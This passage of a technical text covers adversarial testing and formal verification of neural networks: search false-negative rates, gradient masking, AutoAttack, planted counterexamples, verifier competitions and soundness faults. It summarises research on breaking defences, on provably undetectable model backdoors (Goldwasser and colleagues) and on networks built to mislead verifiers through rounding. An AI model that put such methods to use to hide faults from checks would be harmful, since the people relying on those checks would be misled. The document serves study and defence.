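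The alternative is to calculate a limit from the network's weights. The simplest method multiplies the largest possible effects of successive layers. The spike network's output weights are 1,000,000, −2,000,000 and 1,000,000, and adding them without their signs gives a limit of 4,000,000. This limit is safe but four times too high, because it ignores how the neurons cancel each other. For a five-input network, the same overestimate would multiply the number of tests by $4^5$, or 1,024. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that such global limits may be quite large for deep networks, although the gradients near a particular input may be much smaller.

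The objection is strongest when it relies on this difference between global and local steepness. In the spike network, the slope is 0 on 99.9998% of the interval, so one test would rule out counterexamples everywhere to the left of the spike, and a second would do the same to the right. For an image, suppose that the correct class leads every other class by 0.6 at the seed, and that the lead cannot fall faster than 3 per unit within the ball where each pixel may change by up to 0.1. The lead can then drop by at most 0.3, so the label stays the same throughout the ball, and testing the seed alone is enough even with 784 pixels.

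If the best available local limit is 10 instead of 3, the lead could drop by 1.0 and the test proves nothing. Splitting the ball in half along every axis would reduce the possible drop to 0.5, but would again require $10^{236}$ tests. The argument therefore depends on finding a small enough limit, which means analysing how the network behaves on every input in the ball, and that is already a verifier's job.

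Covering is also feasible for properties that let only a few pixels change. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) measures the size of a change by the number of pixels it affects, and proves that a grid search finds the true minimum to within a known error if the network is Lipschitz continuous. For 8-bit digit images, the tester can even try every variant without assuming Lipschitz continuity, provided very few pixels change. A seed has 199,920 variants that differ from it in exactly one pixel, about 20 billion that differ in exactly two, and over a thousand trillion that differ in exactly three.

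For larger sets of changes, a search has to rely on some regularity in the network to lead it to errors, and there isn't always one it can use. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some networks have failing inputs that no efficient search will find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

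## How often do searches miss counterexamples that exist?

It takes deliberate work to build a network whose errors no efficient search can find. How often searches miss errors in ordinary trained networks is a matter of measurement, and the usual measure is the false negative rate. In image testing, one case is normally a seed together with all the permitted changes to it. If $V$ seeds have at least one counterexample among those changes, and the search finds one for $F$ of them, then

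$$\text{false negative rate} = \frac{V - F}{V}$$

Suppose a network correctly labels all 1,000 images in a test set. For 430 of them, some permitted change causes an error, and the search finds such a change for 400 of those. It misses 30 of 430, so its false negative rate is about 7%. Researchers usually publish robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the search found no counterexample. In this example, the measured robust accuracy is 60%, while the true figure is 57%.

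The chance that an empty search result is wrong differs from the false negative rate because it also depends on how many images have counterexamples, and it is highest when almost all of them do. The search found nothing for 600 images, and 30 of those results, or 5%, are false. If 950 images had a counterexample and the search still missed 7% of them, it would find nothing for about 117 images, and 57% of those results would be false.

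Counting $F$ is easy, but $V$ includes the cases that the search missed. Researchers have three ways to find or estimate it:

| Yardstick | Where $V$ comes from | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | A program finds a counterexample or proves that there is none, for every seed | Misses on networks too large for the verifier, or on seeds where it runs out of time |
| Stronger search | A later search finds counterexamples that the earlier one missed | Anything that both searches miss |
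| Planted counterexamples | Testers alter the network so that every seed has one | Whether real counterexamples are as easy to find |

Comparing a search with a stronger one gives only a minimum for the original search's miss rate. If the stronger search brought the total in the example to 415, the original would appear to have missed 15 of 415 counterexamples, or 3.6%, instead of 7%.

### Comparing searches with the exact answer

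Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran PGD and an exact verifier on small image classifiers. For five MNIST classifiers, the verifier determined whether each test image had a counterexample.

| Largest change per pixel | Wrong with no change | Wrong after PGD | Wrong, exact answer | PGD's false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
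| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.1 (another design) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. It excludes images that the network misclassifies before any change is made, because finding those takes no search. Counting them as finds would lower the rate in the bottom row from 43% to 20%.

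PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest counterexample was close to the seed, and failed much more often when it was near the distance limit. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that a distant counterexample usually leaves fewer starting points from which the gradient leads to an error. They used a single random start per image for this analysis, so restarts would probably have found some of the missed counterexamples. They also note that a network could look robust to PGD because most of its counterexamples lie just inside the limit.

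Verifier timeouts can leave the exact miss rate unknown. On another digit network, the verifier reached its 20-minute limit for 16% of the images, so PGD's miss rate was between 28% and 72%, depending on how many of those images have a counterexample. The verifier timed out on few images for the largest network, a photograph classifier with 107,496 ReLU neurons, and PGD's miss rate there was between 18% and 23%. But that network mislabels 73% of unaltered photographs, so it poorly represents networks that people would use.

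Other comparisons measure how far away the nearest counterexample is. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested the C&W attack on a very small network, measuring distance as the largest change to any pixel. The counterexamples the attack found were on average within 11.6% of the true minimum distance, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower. When the search started a small step from the seed towards the nearest counterexample, it found that counterexample, so the gradient could lead there and the earlier misses were due to the starting point.

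In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) made a much larger comparison, with 18 small networks and over 2,200 images from each of two datasets. They ran seven searches on every image and kept the closest counterexample found. On average, its distance from the original image was only 4.1% above the exact minimum for MNIST digits and 2.2% above it for CIFAR-10 photographs.

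When a search overestimates the distance to the nearest counterexample, the result is a false negative only if the distance limit lies between the true distance and the estimate. Suppose the nearest counterexample changes each pixel by at most 0.098, and the search finds only one at 0.101. The search misses an error if the limit is 0.1, but not if it is 0.2. The false negative rate therefore depends on how many images have their nearest counterexample just inside the limit, which an average distance doesn't show.

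Marro and Lombardi also had to leave out the cases that the exact solver could not finish, which averaged 12% for digits and 16% for photographs. These cases may be hard for searches too. Their networks had at most about 80,000 weights. They prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a counterexample near a given input is NP-complete, so no known search is fast on every network and also finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

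### How a network can hide its errors from a gradient

For larger networks, most of the evidence comes from later, stronger searches. Much of it concerns gradient masking, in which the gradients fail to guide a search to counterexamples that exist. Gradient masking can occur unintentionally.

Suppose a classifier gives the right class a score of 2 and the only other class a score of 0. The usual loss converts these scores into probabilities, 88% and 12%, and its gradient is proportional to the 12%. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no input's label, so every counterexample remains. But the wrong class now has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the search has no direction to follow.

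*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a photograph classifier that labels 81.30% of unchanged test images correctly. A gradient search with the usual loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of searches lowered it to 40.22%. The first search therefore missed counterexamples for at least 39% of the test images.

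Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a network's obscurity to a search $f$ as

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is its true average loss under the worst permitted changes, and $\hat L$ is the loss under the changes the search finds. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, obscurity is the share of all test images for which the search misses a counterexample. In the invented example, it is 3%.

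Uesato and colleagues re-tested several published defences, or methods meant to make networks robust, to estimate how many counterexamples earlier searches had missed. Their search compares outputs at nearby inputs instead of using the network's gradient. One defence, which removes noise from photographs, had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, but the new search reduced its accuracy to 0%. The original search had therefore missed a counterexample for at least three in four images. The accuracy of another defence, PixelDefend, fell from 75% to below 10%.

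Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them masked gradients through their design. Some contained steps with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Searches that allowed for these effects defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the defences and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three.

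Adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to a network's training data, held up much better. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its original evaluation had included the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting a weak search. For example, a search that may change an image without limit should always cause an error, so one that fails is too weak. Random sampling should not find errors where a gradient search finds none, and raising the limit on changes should let a search find more errors. These checks don't detect every case of masking.

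### Better evaluations that still missed errors

In early 2019, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown by others to be incorrect, and they published guidelines for better evaluations. Researchers also increasingly tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are searches designed for the specific defence being tested.

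Adaptive evaluations became more common, but they still missed counterexamples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had come with adaptive evaluations, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give the failure rate of defences in general, but they reported every defence they selected.

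K-winners-take-all, one of the thirteen defences, replaces ReLU with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations in a layer. A tiny change to the input can change which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the gradient at one point is of little use for predicting the output at nearby points. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured an accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%, lower than with adversarial training alone. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive evaluation cannot be automated.

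Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no adjustment. It runs four searches and counts an image as a failure if any of them finds a counterexample. Two are improved versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the network's output scores are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth makes random changes and uses only the output scores. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each search. A lower figure means the search found more errors.

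| Network | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | Smallest change | Random changes | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| The classifier with vanishing gradients | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the k-winners-take-all network, the search for the smallest change found no counterexamples, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unchanged images. The random search did best on this network, although it was the weakest on the adversarially trained one.

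Across 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Among the 46 networks in the main results, the median drop was about 4 points, so the typical original evaluation overstated robustness somewhat.

AutoAttack misses errors too. It reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.50%, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% with almost the same limit on changes to the input. The two teams may have tested differently trained copies of the network, but the 18-point gap is probably due more to the searches than to the training.

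### RobustBench and current practice

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, and remains its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 RobustBench models for the most common CIFAR-10 test, which allows changes of up to 8/255 per value. The ranking also shows some known misses, because it lists the best known accuracy for each defence alongside AutoAttack's result (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

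Some evaluations run only part of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports one that used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps per search instead of 100, and no search for the smallest change. Using fewer images makes the result noisier but doesn't favour the network. Using fewer steps and fewer searches can only make the test miss errors. The paper defends these cuts by arguing that vulnerable images often fail within a few steps and that the omitted search posed no threat to its models. That may be true, but the omitted search was the best of the four on the classifier with vanishing gradients.

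Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack gives no indication of how close it comes to the worst case, so a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak search. They run a large pool of searches and record, for each image $x$, the smallest change with which any search $a$ in the pool $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds:

$$d_{*}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} d_a(x)$$

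These distances give a curve of the accuracy left at every limit on the change to an image, and a single search or a smaller combination can be scored by how closely its own curve follows this one. The researchers compared their combinations with AutoAttack on 13 defences that they had not used to choose the combinations. When they measured an image's change by its overall (Euclidean) size, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 runs of the network per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. When they measured it by the largest change to any one value, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of the 13.

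The pool still only provides a stronger search to compare against, so its curve omits any counterexample that every search in the pool misses. But testers can use the curve to see how much a larger budget improves the result and how much the result depends on the chosen limit. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's usual limits, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in one ranking.

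New defences continue to fail when tested more thoroughly. Purification, for example, uses an image generator to clean up each input before it is classified. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), Lee and Kim broke an earlier purification method and proposed an improved one, but tested the new method only with the attack that had broken the old one. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) cites work showing that faulty gradients and too few trials had made such methods appear more robust than they were. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, shows gradient masking under some training settings.

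### Counterexamples planted on purpose

Re-evaluations reveal a weak search only after someone has built a better one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, designed a test that can do so beforehand. It alters the network so that a counterexample is certain to exist:

1. Take a test image and make random copies with small changes. Some copies lie well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at it.
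2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The original image belongs with the inner copies.
3. Skip the image if the new layer makes any mistake on these copies. Otherwise, every copy at the limit is a permitted change that alters the label, so it is a planted counterexample.
4. Run the original search on the altered network, and check whether it finds any counterexample.

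A search passes if it succeeds for at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also try about the same number of random changes as the search makes. If random changes succeed nearly as often, the planted counterexamples are too easy to find, and passing is only weak evidence that the search works well. If the planted counterexamples are too hard to find, even a search that works well on the original network may fail.

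Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed when tested on altered networks. The worst found a counterexample for only 4% of the images, a false negative rate of 96%. Its code let part of the network keep changing during the search. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and allowed more steps, the search found a counterexample every time. On the original network, the corrected search reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

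Stronger searches eventually showed all thirteen evaluations to be inadequate, so eleven of thirteen measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. In one of the two it missed, the search worked but started from the network's own label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not expose this fault because the altered network labels every original image correctly. In the other, the planted counterexamples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time.

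Four of the stronger searches that defeated these defences, including two from AutoAttack's collection, also failed the test. They had found enough errors to refute the original claims, but they may have missed others. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because real counterexamples may be harder to find than planted ones.

### Has better evaluation closed the gap?

For ordinary classifiers and small pixel changes, the evidence largely suggests that standard tests and adaptive attacks have since fixed most of these early mistakes. The one network in Croce and Hein's comparison for which AutoAttack found no drop had already been tested with a PGD search using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The two results differed by 0.03 percentage points.

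For one digit classifier in the same comparison, the search results can be checked against a proof. The classifier labels 98.38% of unchanged images correctly, and its developers reported 96.38% under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%, and a verifier had proved that the true figure is at least 93.32%. The original evaluation overstated accuracy under attack by only a few percentage points, but if all these figures refer to the same images, it missed at least 55% of the images with a counterexample, while AutoAttack missed at most 13%.

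Searches are much less reliable for networks with unusual designs. Standard searches assume that a network responds to small changes in certain ways, and a new defence may violate those assumptions, as k-winners-take-all did. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, depend on the skill and effort of the people who design them, who are often the defence's own developers. Testing whether a search can find planted counterexamples helps, but someone has to adapt the test to each new kind of network.

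All these measurements also concern small changes to an image's pixels, where the limit on the change is exact and the correct label stays the same. They give no false negative rate for a search that adds fog to road pictures, bends the strokes of a digit or rewords a question for a language model. An exact verifier would need a mathematical description of every permitted change, which is hard to write for fog and harder for the wording of a question.

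## Can formal verification rule out what a search may have missed?

A verifier is a program that tries to settle a property for every input in a set at once. A search runs the network on one input at a time, whereas a verifier calculates from the weights what a whole range of inputs can produce. It has three possible results:

- **Proved:** no input in the set breaks the property.
- **Refuted:** the verifier has found a counterexample.
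- **Undecided:** the verifier ran out of time or its method was too coarse, so a counterexample may or may not exist.

A proof rules out counterexamples among untested inputs, as long as someone can describe the set of inputs exactly and the verifier works correctly.

### Bounds on the spike network

The spike network from the section on failed searches has one input between 0 and 1, and its output exceeds the limit of 0.5 only on an interval one millionth wide.

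The simplest verifier uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have. For inputs from 0 to 1, the three activations can be at most 0.5, 0.499999 and 0.499998, and none can be below 0. The output adds the first and third activations, subtracts twice the second, and divides by 0.000001. It therefore can't exceed

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.499998}{0.000001} = 999{,}998$$

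The bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, since the true maximum is 1. It is calculated as if the first and third neurons could be at their highest while the second is at 0, but no single input produces all three values.

Splitting the range at the three points where a neuron switches on removes the problem:

| Inputs | Neurons that are on | Output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|
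| 0 to 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.500001 | First | $1{,}000{,}000\,(x - 0.5)$ | 1 |
| 0.500001 to 0.500002 | First and second | $2 - 1{,}000{,}000\,(x - 0.5)$ | 1 |
| 0.500002 to 1 | All three | 0 | 0 |

The verifier then only needs to check the ends of each straight piece, and it finds the error at 0.500001. If the limit were 1.5 instead of 0.5, checking the same four pieces would prove the property.

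### Why the cases multiply

A verifier can fix which ReLU neurons are on, as concolic testing does, and solve the linear formula that remains. But 300 neurons have up to $2^{300}$ on/off patterns, a number with 91 digits.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented in 2017, avoids most case splits by delaying them. It treats each neuron's sum and its activation as two separate unknowns and first solves the linear constraints alone. It then repairs the neurons whose activation doesn't match their sum. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same neuron many times.

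Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. Each variable in a puzzle is true or false, and each clause lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ is 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up one such neuron per clause, and the verifier searches for an input that makes the total 0. The input must also make $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ equal 0 for each variable, which restricts every variable to 0 or 1. Such an input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly.

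That is a statement about the worst case. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, includes 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools decided all 100 correctly. The competition also uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 neurons. In the original verification of these networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 properties within a limit of about two minutes per property.

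### Tighter bounds, fewer splits

The fastest verifiers combine splitting with linear bounds, which keep track of how a neuron depends on the input. If a neuron's sum $u$ lies between $l$ and $h$, with $l$ negative and $h$ positive, then

$$\alpha u \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(u) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(u - l)}{h - l}$$

for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The verifier replaces each neuron by one of these two lines, carries the lines through to the output, and gets a single line that the output can't cross. In the spike network, it needs the upper line for the first and third neurons and the lower line for the second, which the output subtracts. The lines partly cancel, as the real activations do. With the best choice of $\alpha$, about 0.5, the bound for the whole range falls from 999,998 to 500,000.

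That is still useless, but linear bounds improve much faster than interval bounds once the verifier starts to split:

| Inputs | Interval bound | Linear bound | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 999,998 | 500,000 | Split at the first neuron |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | None: no error here |
| 0.5 to 1 | 999,998 | 2 | Split at the second neuron |
| 0.5 to 0.500001 | 1 | 1 | Check the end: 0.500001 is an error |
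| 0.500001 to 1 | 999,998 | 1 | Not needed |

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates a bound for each part, discards the parts where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest. With a limit of 1.5, the linear bounds would prove the property after two splits, while the interval bounds would need a third.

α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, works this way. It uses gradients to find good values of $\alpha$ for all neurons together, builds the conditions "this neuron is on" and "this neuron is off" into the bounds, and handles many parts at once on a graphics card. For smaller networks it can also call an exact optimiser.

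Neurons that stay on or stay off for the whole set need no split, so the difficulty of a proof depends partly on how the network is written. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more neurons that can switch between on and off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Search first, then prove

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete if it always reaches a decision given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Checking every linear piece of a ReLU network is sound and complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

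Finding a counterexample is often much cheaper than a proof, so many tools search first and try to prove only what the search has failed to refute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, does nothing else. It runs PGD, the gradient search described earlier, and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. Comparing it with α,β-CROWN shows how much a stronger verifier adds:

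| Benchmark | Properties | Refuted by SuperSimple | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 200 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 38 | 47 | 54 | 139 |
| Logic puzzles | 100 | 34 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| Hidden counterexamples | 60 | 0 | 45 | 11 | 14 |

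(SuperSimple proved nothing on the photographs because the benchmark's designers had left out properties that simple bounds could prove.)

For the sentence classifiers, PGD refuted every property that had a counterexample. For the last benchmark, it refuted none of the 60 properties, although at least 45 had counterexamples. The benchmark's designers had trained its networks so that searches like PGD would miss their errors. A tester who sees only that PGD failed to refute a property can't tell whether the property has no counterexample or PGD missed one.

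SobolBox, another entry, treats a failed search as a proof. It samples inputs, refines the most promising ones, and reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the previous year's results. On 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers, SobolBox reported 795 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 647. These verdicts outnumber the properties by 362, so at least 362 of SobolBox's proofs, or 46%, conflicted with a counterexample.

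Many of those counterexamples must have been very slight. The organisers counted 55 of SobolBox's answers across the main track as wrong when they required a counterexample to break the property exactly on their own machine, and 437 when they allowed it to fall short by a millionth.

### What verifiers decided in 2025 and 2026

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. These are α,β-CROWN's results in the main track:

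| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Proved | 1,493 (55.3%) | 1,982 (58.8%) |
| Refuted | 1,082 (40.1%) | 1,182 (35.0%) |
| Not decided correctly | 124 (4.6%) | 209 (6.2%) |

The last figure for 2026 includes one answer that the organisers judged wrong. The 2026 track had eight more benchmarks, some of them hard, so the slight rise in undecided problems doesn't mean the tool got worse.

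These shares depend heavily on which problems people submit. Nearly a third of the 2026 problems are about the sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). α,β-CROWN solved all of these problems. Without that benchmark, the undecided share would be 9.1%.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some let only a single pixel change. The two vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind language models, have at most 76,000 parameters, but the tool left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. Those properties allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operations than ordinary ReLU networks, so the bounds loosen quickly.

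Giving a verifier more time lets it decide more problems, but some remain undecided. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems from six image classifiers. It left 5.0% undecided overall and 14.3% for the worst network. These networks were trained with methods meant to make proofs easier, which lowers accuracy. One of them labels 83.5% of unchanged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

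### A certificate with a stated probability

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's neurons, so it works for much larger networks. It builds a new classifier from the original network. To label a picture, the new classifier makes many copies with random noise added, runs the original network on each, and returns the most common label.

Suppose that the noise in each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the top label has probability $p$, which is above one half. Moving the picture by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the probability of the label falls to

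$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the Euclidean size of the change. This is above one half as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

so no smaller change can alter the label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

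Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, then $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$ with 99.9% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$, 100 copies give a safe distance of 0.38, and 100,000 copies give 0.95, so running the network a thousand times as often makes the distance two and a half times as large. If someone certifies 10,000 pictures at this confidence level, up to ten of the certificates may be wrong on average.

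The certified distances are also smaller than they look. A change of 0.95 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph is about 0.0025 per value, less than one grey level. The change that turned the panda into a gibbon has a size of 2.7 on this scale, so even the larger certified distance does not cover it. Adding noise also makes the pictures harder to classify. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it proves nothing about the original network if a developer deploys that instead.

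Some verifiers also resort to statistical guarantees. For large networks, NNV can use conformal prediction, for which its developers promise only probabilistic results. In 2025, NNV reported 190 proofs on a benchmark of 200 properties of photograph classifiers, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so at least 19 properties got both verdicts. NNV lost no points for this under the stricter rule for counterexamples and came first on that benchmark, but it came last with the tolerance of a millionth. The results don't show which method produced the conflicting proofs, but conformal prediction seems the likely source.

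### How much ground a proof covers

Most of these proofs cover only inputs very close to one chosen input. A proof for one picture of a stop sign does not cover another picture of the same sign. Even proofs about realistic changes can cover only a tiny range. In one benchmark, the task is to verify whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

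For small controllers, verifiers can do much better. In the cersyve benchmark, a verifier must decide whether a safety property holds everywhere in a bounded space of possible states, such as positions and speeds. The systems have two to six state variables, and the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Three tools decided all 12 of these problems, proving six properties and refuting six. It is therefore reasonable to ask for a proof covering a network's whole input range if the network steers something from a handful of sensor readings.

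One way to verify an image classifier beyond a small pixel ball is to put a generator in front of it and verify the two as a single network. In one such benchmark, a few inputs control how far the generator slants a handwritten digit, and the property to verify is that the classifier reads every resulting image correctly. Six tools decided all 72 problems. The proofs cover large changes to many pixel values, and a pixel ball big enough to include those changes would also include a great deal of noise. However, the proofs hold only for slants that the generator can draw.

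### Rounding can undo a proof

Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. So $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore compute different activations for it.

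Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs that contradict the results of two verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the machine's arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled all the verifiers they were tested on. A verifier may correctly bound what a network would output in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed network's output is much harder computationally.

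Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so these results matter most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. For an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly where the output is already very close to the limit. A proof that leaves a margin is then much safer, provided the margin is larger than any rounding error on the deployed machine. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say its calculations on ordinary processors also account for rounding.

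In 2025 the organisers found close cases in which a counterexample violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they required the input to lie inside the permitted set, with no tolerance, and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to declare another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues admit this is a compromise, because the reference calculation is itself rounded.

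### Faults in the verifiers

Unlike a counterexample, a proof usually requires trust in the program that produced it, and verifiers are large programs with bugs.

Competitions detect a false proof mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points. This happened in 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire benchmark of vision transformers on which no tool had found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound.

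In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built networks for which the right answer is known. They chose a counterexample near the edge of each permitted set and trained the network to get it narrowly wrong, while training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. Unlike the planted counterexamples described earlier, these are meant to be missed by the search, so that the verifier has to attempt a proof that can't succeed.

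Three verifiers reported such proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | With average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | With average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | With the tanh activation function | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou (2023 version) | Vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

The counts for the first two verifiers are from runs that split on neurons; splitting on inputs gave lower counts. Both verifiers had the same fault because they used the same library to calculate bounds. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average, and the library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the error, since they agreed. DeepXplore has the same weakness when all its networks make the same mistake. The library's developers have fixed the fault.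 The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside solver.

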